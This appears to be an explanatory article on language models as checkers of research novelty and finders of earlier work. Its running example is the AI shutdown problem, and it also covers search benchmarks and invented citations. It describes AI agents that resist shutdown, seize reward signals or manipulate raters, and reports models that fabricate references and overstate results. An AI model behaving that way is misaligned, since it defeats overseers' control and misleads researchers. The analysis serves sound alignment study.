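# Language models as critics of research ideas and finders of earlier work

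## What researchers ask a language model to check

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 97% and spread the other 3% over thousands of alternatives. It writes by repeatedly making such choices. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers use them to write code, summarise papers and vet ideas. Before spending months on a project, a researcher describes it to a model and asks whether somebody has already done it or whether it has a flaw. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, writes that researchers often ask whether anyone has studied their question, and that reviewers face the same question when they judge what a submitted paper adds.

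Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, asked for such a checker before models could do the job well. In 2022 the research organisation Ought, which was developing a research assistant called Elicit, offered $200 to $2,000 for each good description of a research task that an AI system might take over. Entries for its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* were due by May 31. The prize grew out of a disagreement. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and Paul Christiano hoped early AI systems would do a good deal of alignment research, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought any system able to do that work would already be dangerous. Ought hoped concrete tasks, each with two to twenty worked examples, would show what the two sides disagreed about.

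One contributor asked for a tool that takes an alignment proposal and returns the common criticisms of it, so that people would waste less effort on dead ends. In one worked example, the proposal is to align a model by training it on human ratings, and the sample answer objects that a clever enough system could seize the reward signal or manipulate the raters. Another request in the same thread, *Task: Why does Eliezer Yudkowsky think this approach is doomed?*, was for a tool to predict Yudkowsky's reply to an approach. A commenter remarked that retrieving old replies would be less useful than working out new ones. Another contributor wanted a critic that takes a stated objective and describes what would really maximise it, such as tiny molecular smiley faces for "maximize smiles".

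Asking a language model whether a research idea is any good can mean asking it to find a duplicate, find a refutation, build a new counterexample or write a critique. A researcher has to check the answer differently in each case.

### A proposal to check

One old alignment proposal can be an example for all four jobs. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it will achieve less of the goal once it is off. The proposal removes that reason by compensating the system. If somebody presses the shutdown button, the system gets credit for the value it would have expected had nobody pressed it.

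The idea comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, so that the AI has to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong's remedy alters the AI's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that the AI acts to maximise. Suppose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1. For worlds where it comes out as 1, the altered function subtracts their average utility and adds the average utility of worlds that have the same history up to that moment but where it comes out as 0. Both results are then worth the same on average. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event do not depend on how likely the explosion is, but warned that an AI able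 to rewrite itself might still undermine the arrangement.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper with Armstrong among its authors, analysed the idea for a shutdown button. They set five requirements. The utility function should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button. It should give the agent no reason to prevent a press and no reason to cause one. The agent should build helpers and successors only if these obey shutdown commands too, and otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. Write U_N for the normal utility and U_S for a utility that rewards shutting down. The agent takes an action a, then observes whether the button is pressed. With no press it receives U_N. With a press it receives U_S + f(a), where

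f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

and E stands for the expected value. If the agent expects 10 units from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, f(a) is 8, and both branches are worth 10. Without the correction the agent would give up some utility to keep people away from the button. With a shutdown reward of 15 it would give up some to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that the corrected agent does shut down after a press and will not pay even a tiny cost merely to change the chance of one. They also found that it fails some of the five requirements.

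### Four jobs

If a researcher thought of the compensation scheme today and asked a model whether it was new, the correct answer would name Armstrong's 2010 report. In a similar real case, a forum writer came up with a scheme for the shutdown problem within minutes and posted it, then took the post down after a colleague suggested comparing it with Armstrong's papers. The scheme was utility indifference plus a known adjustment.

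Earlier work is any paper, post or report that existed before an idea and bears on it. A duplicate is earlier work that already carries out the essential parts of the idea. A researcher verifies a reported duplicate by reading it and comparing it with the idea part by part. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), 13 experts did this for 50 AI-written research documents, scoring each from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched methods in one or two earlier papers one to one, and a 4 meant that a significant part of it came from two or three earlier papers. The experts gave 18 documents a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the source papers' authors, though they couldn't reach all of them, and the authors who replied confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents.

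Earlier papers often cover a research question only in part, so Zyskind grades coverage from 0 to 4. A grade of 4 means the earlier paper answers the question. A 3 means it differs in one core part (the setting, method, outcome or study design), and a 2 means it differs in several.

A report that no duplicate exists is much harder to verify than a report that one does, because a search that finds nothing only rules out duplicates in the places searched. The European Patent Office warns in *What is prior art?* that inventors often assume an invention is new because no shop sells it. The office's definition of prior art, the patent term for earlier work, includes even old ideas that cannot possibly work. Finding a duplicate therefore shows that somebody already had the idea, but not whether it was any good.

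A researcher may ask a model to find a refutation, a published argument or result showing that an idea fails. A correct answer must identify both the document and the exact version of the idea it refutes. For example, *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, shows that an agent with its utility indifference formula, writing the control software for heavy construction machinery, would not accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. The correction term f(a) offsets any loss under the shutdown utility function U_S, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring shutdown. The paper adds that Armstrong's version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. A researcher who remembered only that *Corrigibility* refutes indifference would miss this difference, which might matter for a new variant.

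To verify a refutation, a reader first has to check that it exists. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, found that one critique listed there did not exist. The reader then has to check that the refutation's assumptions hold for the new proposal and that its reasoning is valid, which may take an expert.

A counterexample is a specific case in which a general claim is false, and a model can build one without any literature. For example, 9 disproves the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime, because it is odd, greater than 1 and equal to 3 × 3. To check a counterexample, a researcher confirms that the case meets every condition of the claim and that the conclusion fails in it. Soares and colleagues found a case with a coin toss in which the compensated agent gains by arranging its own shutdown, and a few lines of arithmetic confirm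 it. Even when a good counterexample takes months to find, a researcher may be able to check it in minutes, and so hardly needs to trust the model that produced it. The claim must be precise enough to be false, however. "Compensation makes shutdown safer" has no counterexample until somebody specifies which systems it covers and what "safer" means.

Vaguer claims call for a critique, which is an argument against a proposal, whether or not the argument succeeds. *Corrigibility* also contains one. The scheme assumes a utility function that rewards shutting down, but it is unclear what shutting down should mean for a system that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping all the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site would require parts of the system to run for days. This suggests that the scheme leaves a difficult part of the problem unaddressed,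 though it does not show that compensation fails. A reader can check whether a critique addresses the actual proposal and whether its factual premises are true, but how much weight it deserves is a matter of judgment, and alignment experts often disagree.

### Searching, judging and counting errors

A model that relies on memory can only report work from its training data, so developers connect models to search tools, which take a query and return a list of documents. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) includes the instructions for one such set-up. Under these instructions, the model starts with a query of three to six words, because a query that is too long returns nothing, and then does up to ten more rounds of searching. A language model that works in a loop like this, choosing each step based on the previous results, is called an agent.

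A model judge is a language model that scores or compares ideas, papers or critiques. Gupta and Pruthi describe a 2024 system by Si and colleagues that combines searching and judging. A model gathers up to 100 papers in at most ten rounds and narrows them to the ten most similar to the proposal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compares the proposal with each of the ten and discards the proposal if any of them is substantially the same. The system discarded only about 1% of proposals. Every document that Gupta and Pruthi's experts rated as a direct copy had passed a check of this kind.

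Recall is the share of the relevant items that a model finds, and precision is the share of its reported items that are correct. Suppose 20 of 100 ideas are duplicates, and a model flags 25 ideas, 15 of them correctly. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Precision also depends on how common duplicates are. If only 4 of the 100 ideas were duplicates and the model made errors at the same rates, it would catch 3 and wrongly flag 12 of the 96 new ideas, so its precision would fall to 20%. Precision measured on a test set with many duplicates can therefore overstate a tool's precision in practice if people mostly use it on new ideas.

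### Two costs

If a model misses a duplicate or a flaw, the researcher puts months into work that somebody has already done or that cannot succeed. The researcher may also drop a good idea because the model reports a duplicate or a flaw that is not there. Zyskind describes both errors in checks for earlier work, and notes that a reviewer may undervalue a paper that answers an open question if the model wrongly reports that the question has already been studied.

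In the example with 20 duplicates, the model misses 5. At three months of work each, these waste 15 months, and the 10 false alarms put 10 new ideas at risk. A more cautious model might flag only 12 ideas and be right about 11. It would put only one new idea at risk but miss 9 duplicates, wasting 27 months. Which model is better depends on what the researcher has at stake, since a missed duplicate matters far more for a doctoral thesis than for a weekend experiment. Missed duplicates are also more likely to be noticed than false alarms. Someone who has repeated an earlier study will often hear about it, if only from a reviewer, but when a false alarm leads someone to abandon a project, little evidence of the mistake remains.

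One contributor to Ought's 2022 thread proposed a tool for spotting hidden errors in past alignment writing, and thought it worth going through thousands of false positives to find one real error, since a single wrong background assumption could change the whole problem. That may be right, but checking a thousand false positives at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks, and alignment arguments may well take longer than that to check.

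### Why alignment is a hard case

Much of the relevant writing is published outside journals. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 survey by Kirchner and colleagues, found that most work on the theoretical foundations of alignment appeared on a website, the Alignment Forum, and had little connection to more applied research. The literature on the shutdown problem is also scattered. Besides Armstrong's report and the workshop paper, it includes a forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, which proves that a weak form of indifference conflicts with making sane bets. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), published in a philosophy journal, proves three theorems about the difficulty of the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to construct goals that give an AI no incentive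 to avoid updates or shutdown.

Even large collections have gaps. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv and all Alignment Forum posts, but it leaves out privately shared documents and Discord conversations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* published a database of papers. A reader then pointed out that the database might lack work from the online journal Distill, and it did.

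The same idea also goes by several names. Armstrong's forum version is titled *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, and Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, presents an "indifferent" agent as a way to stop AI systems from manipulating how they learn their values. Soares and colleagues credit a forthcoming paper by Armstrong, apparently this one, but do not cite the 2010 report, so their references don't lead readers to the idea's origin. Some equivalent descriptions share hardly any words. Soares and colleagues proved that, before the button is pressed, the compensated agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it. A proposal to change an AI's beliefs about its button can therefore amount to much the same thing as a proposal to compensate it. These differences in wording make earlier work harder to find. *Ground,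 Iterate, Trace* instructs the model to avoid an idea's own invented terms, because search engines match only wording that published papers already use, but that helps less in a field without settled terms. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) says that alignment has a range of naming conventions and ways of dividing up the problem, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists a shared glossary as a project someone should take on.

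Another problem is the lack of agreed tests. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) argues that researchers can act on a proposal once it states in advance which result would refute it, and that "idea quality" gives a judge no rule for deciding. Some alignment problems can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of correcting an early version of the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8. In around 60 hours, it brought the early version's alignment scores close to those of the released model. With a score like that, researchers can identify a bad idea within hours without having to argue about it.

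The compensation scheme has no comparable score. Its claims are about what an agent would do once it could disable its own shutdown code or talk its programmers out of pressing the button. Soares and colleagues examined those claims using proofs about a toy model with three time steps, and they were not sure that their five requirements fully captured the behaviour they wanted.

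## How models search for earlier work, and what they miss

Academic indexes hold many millions of papers, far more than a model could read for every idea. Systems that check for earlier work therefore narrow the field in stages, starting with fast, crude methods and ending with careful reading. The Idea Novelty Checker, from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), takes a short description of an idea. The systems in *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2026) start from a finished paper submitted to a conference.

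### From an idea to a shortlist

Earlier work may cover only part of an idea, so OpenNovelty first splits the paper into parts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picks out the core task and one to three claimed contributions. It has to describe the core task in the field's general vocabulary, without names coined in the paper. For Armstrong's compensation scheme, the core task could be "removing an AI agent's incentive to resist shutdown", and the contribution could be "crediting the agent with the value it expected to get if nobody pressed the button". The model then writes a query and two paraphrases for each part, for a total of 6 to 12 queries per paper.

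Search engines match queries to papers in two main ways. Keyword search looks for papers that contain the query's words, giving rare words more weight. It may miss a paper that uses different words for the same idea, such as "indifference" when the query is about compensating an agent. Embedding search uses a model trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, and returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Shahid and colleagues combine keyword queries with a search that compares the whole idea with passages of about 500 words, which can find a paper where the idea appears somewhere in the middle.

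Following references also helps, because a paper may cite the work it extends even when the two share little vocabulary, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a system that read a paper's bibliography, then the bibliographies of the papers in it, had about ten times the recall of plain keyword search. Afzal and colleagues start with the submission's own references and add the results of five keyword queries. In a test on 100 submissions, keyword search without those references recovered 32% of the full system's top ten papers. Someone who has an idea but no draft has no reference list to follow, so they first need to find a good starting paper by search.

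The combined results can run to thousands. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 queries for one paper returned 2,328 results, and that checking relevance, removing duplicates and capping each list cut these to 73. The Idea Novelty Checker uses embeddings to choose 100 papers. GPT-4o then reranks them by comparing each paper's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application with the idea's, and keeps the top ten.

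For the final comparison, the Idea Novelty Checker gives a model the ten titles and abstracts and asks whether the idea is new. An abstract can leave out the detail that makes two papers alike, so OpenNovelty compares full texts, one earlier paper at a time. Before Claude, the model it uses, can report that an earlier paper undercuts a claim, it has to quote matching passages from both papers. A separate program checks that the quotes appear in the papers, and if they don't, the system withdraws the report. This guards against invented references and overlaps. But OpenNovelty cannot determine whether two equations are equivalent, which would be a handicap with the compensation scheme because the formula for f(a) is central to it.

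### What the designs have shown

The Idea Novelty Checker agreed with expert labels on 81% of 32 test ideas. The test supplied ten papers for each idea in advance, so it measured the system's judgment, not its search. To test the search, Shahid and colleagues ran the system on 58 ideas that were not new, with and without some of its parts. The full version identified 52 of them as not new. It identified 8 when the reranker ranked papers by general relevance instead of the four facets, and 3 when it used keyword search alone.

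The drop from 52 to 8 is hard to take at face value. On average the two rerankers agreed on eight of the ten papers, so the difference in verdicts must have come from the other two or so. Those two may usually be the papers that matter, or the verdicts may be too sensitive to small changes in the papers. The test also contained no new ideas, so a checker that always answered "not novel" would have been right about all 58.

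Afzal and colleagues also evaluated verdicts, comparing their system with human reviews of 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. According to GPT-4.1, which served as the judge, the system reached the reviewers' conclusion about novelty in 75% of cases, whereas human reviewers agreed with each other in 63%. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published all the reports, but had not yet measured how much relevant work it misses.

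### How much of the literature searches find

Benchmarks test literature search by pairing queries with the papers that a good search should return. LitSearch, which *Lacuna* (2026) uses as one of its tests, has 597 queries on machine learning and language processing, with 574 correct papers in total. *IRPAPERS* (2026) notes that embedding search did better than Google Scholar on LitSearch.

A harder test is to find every relevant paper. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,111 computer science queries, each with 5 to 200 correct papers. Google Scholar found 10% of the correct papers, and the best specialised search agent, PaperScout, found 35%. Pan and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on 100 queries that doctoral researchers had checked and refined, giving the models the same search tools and up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol found 65% of the correct papers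 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 42%. GPT-5.6-Sol ran many short searches, averaging three words, and went through about 1,095 candidate papers per query, compared with 419 for Gemini.

Even GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell to about 41% on queries that restricted which papers counted. One such query was for papers on remote data replication, excluding local replication. Three specialised agents treated the excluded term as a search term and found none of the eight correct papers. Checks for earlier work often take this form, because the researcher wants to know whether anyone has done the same work without a particular assumption.

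Recall is lower still when measured against the papers that experts cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), OpenAI's o3 found 21% of them, and the best of three newer agents found 25%. But citation lists are a poor standard for judging a search. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* documents that authors routinely cite papers for reasons other than their topic, so missing some of them probably did no harm.

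Someone looking for a duplicate doesn't need every relevant paper. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested searches on 500 ICLR 2025 submissions. Within 90 results, keyword search returned 41% of the relevant papers on average, but it returned at least one for 89% of the submissions. One relevant paper can give a newcomer a way into a literature, but it may not be the particular paper a researcher needs.

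In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested an agent, labeled gpt-5.6-luna, on 540 questions that each described a single paper to find. When the agent used short keyword queries, the right paper appeared in its search results for 476 questions (88%), but the agent answered only 133 (25%) correctly. For 277 questions, the right paper appeared in the results, but the agent never opened it and gave a wrong answer. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent left it unopened about half the time.

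Li and Zhao then forced the agent to look inside a paper after each search. It tried to read papers 27% more often, but the number of questions for which it opened the right paper rose only from 191 to 199, and its accuracy did not change. So some of the papers that seem to be missing were in the search results, but the model passed over them. A researcher can recover some of these by asking for the full list of results and skimming the titles.

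### One idea under several names

The Kalman filter is engineers' standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Researchers who study drug doses call the same mathematics Bayesian forecasting, and geoscientists call it data assimilation. Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, collected 109 papers from 18 such families of methods and tested whether a search could match them across fields. Searching the abstracts gave an average precision of 0.222, on a scale where 1 means that all the true matches come first. Kulikowski then had Claude Haiku describe what each paper computes, without field terms or method names, and searching these descriptions raised the score to 0.513. Four embedding models trained on scientific papers did worse on the abstracts than plain word matching. They had learned to group papers by topic and citations, but this task requires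 grouping them by what they compute.

*Comparability in the public olfactory record* (2026) counts 52,271 works whose titles or abstracts use at least one of six terms for related problems of comparing measurements. Twelve of the 15 possible pairs of terms never occur together in a single work. One such pair is "measurement invariance" and "calibration transfer", which are the names for the same idea in psychology and chemistry. Somebody who searches for one of these terms is unlikely to come across the other.

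Like Kulikowski, a researcher can have a model restate an idea in plain mathematical terms before it searches. That might help with the shutdown problem, where "compensation", "indifference" and "believing that nobody will press the button" describe much the same agent. But Kulikowski also rewrote the papers, which users of an ordinary search engine cannot do, so restating the idea would probably help them less.

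Rewording a query does not help if the index lacks the document. ScholarQuest covers only papers on arXiv, so its recall figures do not apply to posts on the Alignment Forum, and Zhang and colleagues warn that OpenNovelty cannot retrieve anything its search engine has not indexed. Following references can also miss earlier work. For example, *Corrigibility* does not cite Armstrong's 2010 report. Recall on the shutdown literature may well be lower than on ScholarQuest, although a model that searches the open web can find forum posts that an academic index leaves out.

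### The ten Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős left behind. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke posted in October 2025 that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open only because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post, and The Decoder described how the claim was quickly refuted.

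*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives a first-hand account of the searches. The researchers gave GPT-5 a link to a problem or a screenshot of it and told it to look for a solution even though the site listed the problem as "open". Their first success was Problem 339, which comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations. Any of the citing papers might have contained the answer, and GPT-5 Pro found the right one on the first query. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet, which undersells what it did.

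Other solutions were harder to find. Problem 515 asks whether a certain integral stays finite along some path. The 1984 paper that settles it is about subharmonic functions, a more general class, and doesn't mention Erdős or the problem. The model had to connect the paper to the problem through the logarithm of the problem's function. The answer to Problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The searchers saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct reference, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

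The announcement was wrong about who had solved the problems, but the episode is good evidence that a model can find earlier work that uses different vocabulary. We can't calculate recall from it, because nobody knows how many of the other "open" problems have published solutions. Some certainly do. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later AI effort on 700 "open" problems, which addressed 13 and found existing solutions for 8 of them. Models also miss earlier solutions. In January 2026, Problem 397 was credited to AI until it turned out to be a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

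Sometimes a model reproduces earlier work without naming it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how few checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. After several faulty arguments, one of which cited an online discussion that never took place, GPT-5 proved a lower bound. Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction that matched the bound, which gave them an exact answer. They then learned that Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. A fresh query asking GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question brought up Alon's paper. A researcher who gets an idea or a proof from a model should therefore ask about earlier work separately, in a new conversation.

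### Proposals with uncredited sources

The AI-written proposals that Gupta and Pruthi examined had the same defect. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", was among four examples that Si and colleagues had published to show what their system could do. It matched, part by part, a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues on measuring a language model's uncertainty. The proposal used the term "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. Lin and colleagues confirmed the match.

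The expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had not noticed the copying. They were scoring novelty and feasibility, whereas Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume copying and look for the source. Experts given those instructions may find too much copying, and in four cases the source papers' authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figure of 24% already accounts for those lower scores.

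To test automatic plagiarism detection, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then asked two models whether each proposal was copied, giving them a search tool, the source paper, or neither.

| Share of copies detected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| With search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Given the source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |

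Both models recognised a copy about nine times in ten when they were given the source. If they did equally well with papers they found themselves, Claude's searches found the source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%, so most failures came from not finding the paper. GPT-4o's score from memory is probably too high, because it had written the disguised copies. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected no copies in a sample of 36 proposals.

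Gupta and Pruthi consider this an easy test because each proposal had a single source, while real proposals often combine several. The test also included no original proposals, so it can't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Both models date from 2024, and the ScholarQuest results suggest that newer models search more persistently.

### What an empty search shows

After the October episode, Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others began to post failed searches on the Erdős site as well. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a result a "soft certificate" that no solution has been published. The strength of this evidence depends on the recall of the search and on how likely it was, before the search, that earlier work existed.

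If other people have already studied 50 out of 100 ideas, a search with 80% recall finds earlier work for 40 of those 50 and misses 10. Suppose the search also wrongly reports earlier work for 10% of the new ideas, for instance because the model misdescribes a paper that leaves the question open. It then makes this mistake for 5 of the 50 new ideas and finds nothing for the other 45. In total, the search finds nothing for 55 ideas, and somebody has already studied 10 of them, so an idea still has an 18% chance of being old after an empty search.

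Now suppose that people have already studied 80 of the 100 ideas, which is plausible for a newcomer's first ideas in a busy field. The same search misses the earlier work for 16 of them and correctly finds nothing for 18 of the 20 new ones. When the search finds nothing for an idea, the chance that someone has already studied it is therefore 16 out of 34, or 47%. The table gives this chance for other cases, always with a false alarm rate of 10%.

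| Recall of the search | 20% studied beforehand | 50% studied beforehand | 80% studied beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 12% | 36% | 69% |
| 25% | 17% | 45% | 77% |

Which row applies is a matter of judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 51% on disguised papers is close to the middle row, and the agent that Li and Zhao tested picked out the right paper about as often as the bottom row assumes. At that rate, an empty search is almost worthless, because it lowers a 50% chance that earlier work exists only to 45%. OpenNovelty misses more by design, because it withdraws any finding it can't support with quotes to spare authors false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that an empty report means only that no retrieved paper undercut the claim.

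A second search can help a great deal if its misses are independent of the first's. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be old or new, and each search has an 80% chance of finding earlier work if it exists. If two independent searches find nothing, the chance that the idea is old falls to about 4%. But two searches of the same index tend to miss the same works. If half of the works that the first search missed are not in the index, further searches there can't bring the chance below about 9%. It is better to search somewhere else or ask a person who knows the field.

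In January 2026, a forum participant known as KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution to Erdős Problem 728, which an AI system had solved on its own, and found none. KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had been credited with solving. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that AI solved the problem and that no earlier solution was found, but adds that one could still exist.

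## References to papers that do not exist

A language model searching for earlier work can also produce references to papers that do not exist. For example, it may answer that somebody refuted an idea years ago and give the authors, title and year of an invented paper.

An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues distinguish it from a sloppy reference, using the example of "Deep learning", a 2015 article in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The sloppy reference misspells the title as "Deep leaning", but a reader can still find the article. The invented one names "Samuel LeCun Jackson" as the author and "Science & Nature" as the journal, and no such article exists. A wrong year or venue is usually sloppy rather than invented, since many papers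 come out first as preprints and later at a conference. A model can also cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and checking titles and authors will not reveal this.

Some references are only partly real. One paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, cited a real article called "DeepFM" but listed Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba as its authors and gave the year and conference of a different paper, which they had written. Anyone counting invented references has to decide how to classify such cases.

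### How a model makes one up

When a language model writes a reference from memory, it picks likely words, as in any other text. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models combine author names, venues and technical terms that are common in a field, such as "Vaswani" and "NeurIPS". References follow a rigid format, so the result looks right. For a famous paper, the likely words are probably also the correct ones, because the reference appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. For a less famous one, such as Armstrong's 2010 report on utility indifference, a model may reproduce the author and topic but not the title, and invent a plausible one.

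Search tools prevent most invented references if ordinary software controls the citations. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a system that retrieves records from a database and gives each a label, such as R1 or R2. The model cites the records only by label. A script then checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record and adds the links and bibliographic details. If a label fails the check, the model must rewrite the answer.

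Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automatic checker. The checker flagged seven as suspicious, and all seven turned out to be real works with faulty records. This is encouraging, but with a sample of only 100, the true rate of invented references could still be as high as about 3%.

A search tool without such a script offers less protection. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still make up or corrupt details while processing the results. A model may also search for part of an answer and write the rest from memory. Even the script only guarantees that a record is in the database, so a fake paper will pass the check if the database includes it.

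### How often models do it

References to papers that do not exist are far more common in model answers than in published papers, because authors remove some of the bad references and find many of their other references without a model. Someone who asks a model about an idea faces the higher rate.

Walters and Wilder made the first careful count of invented references in 2023. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes how they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references, and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

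Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and collected 375,440. They counted a reference as invented if they could find no paper whose title matched at least 90% of its title, letter for letter. The best model invented 14% of its references and the worst 95%. When they applied the same test to references from real papers, only 0.4% failed, so matching errors explain little of the result.

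*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured the share of dead web links in answers from models with search. The share ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Some models had invented all their dead links, while others often linked to pages that had once existed. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, because a real paper can have a dead link and an invented one can have a working link.

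A small study, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, found that all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, were real. DeepSeek invented 13 of its 39 references, and ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none, but 34 of its 40 references were mentions of guidelines too vague for a reader to look up.

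*GhostCite* appeared in February 2026 and the study of links in April, so neither covers models released since. Newer models may well do better, especially when they search.

### What invented references look like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 100 invented references from NeurIPS 2025, listed by Shmatko and colleagues, into five types.

| Type | What is wrong | Cases |
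|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifiers are all made up | 66 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and made-up details appear together | 27 |
| Identifier hijacking | The link or identifier leads to a real but different paper | 4 |
| Placeholder hallucination | The model left a template unfilled | 2 |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field, but no such work exists | 1 |

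Made-up references are easy to spot when they contain placeholder text. One reference in a published paper lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others". They are much harder to spot when the author and title are plausible. One example from AI safety credits "Nanda, N." with a 2023 work called "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". Neel Nanda is a well-known researcher who wrote several similar pieces that year, but he did not write this one.

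The boundaries between the types are blurry, and most total fabrications also have a title that suits the field. Ansari, who did all the sorting alone, gave every reference a second type as well as a main one. This procedure guaranteed that all 100 references would combine several kinds of failure, which Ansari presents as a critical finding. Counting both main and second types, 33 of the 100 references had an identifier that led to a different real paper, so a reader who only tests whether the link works would accept a third of them.

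At least one "total fabrication" was meant to cite a real paper. The reference was to "Mineclip", supposedly by Mehdi Azabou and others. After Shmatko and colleagues published their list, the authors who had cited it explained that they meant "Mine your own view", which Azabou wrote with different co-authors. The NeurIPS board had suggested to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that such errors may arise when authors know which paper they want, give a model a partial description, and ask it to format the reference.

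Ansari also suspects that models learn some invented references from their training data, because one of the 100 had appeared in an earlier preprint. But that preprint and the NeurIPS paper that contains the same reference both present a method called NFL-BA, so they are apparently versions of the same paper. The authors may instead have copied their own reference list.

### How many reach published papers

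The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Zhao and colleagues searched two large databases for each title. For titles without a match, they used a model to discard entries that were not academic references and repair titles that their software had garbled. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

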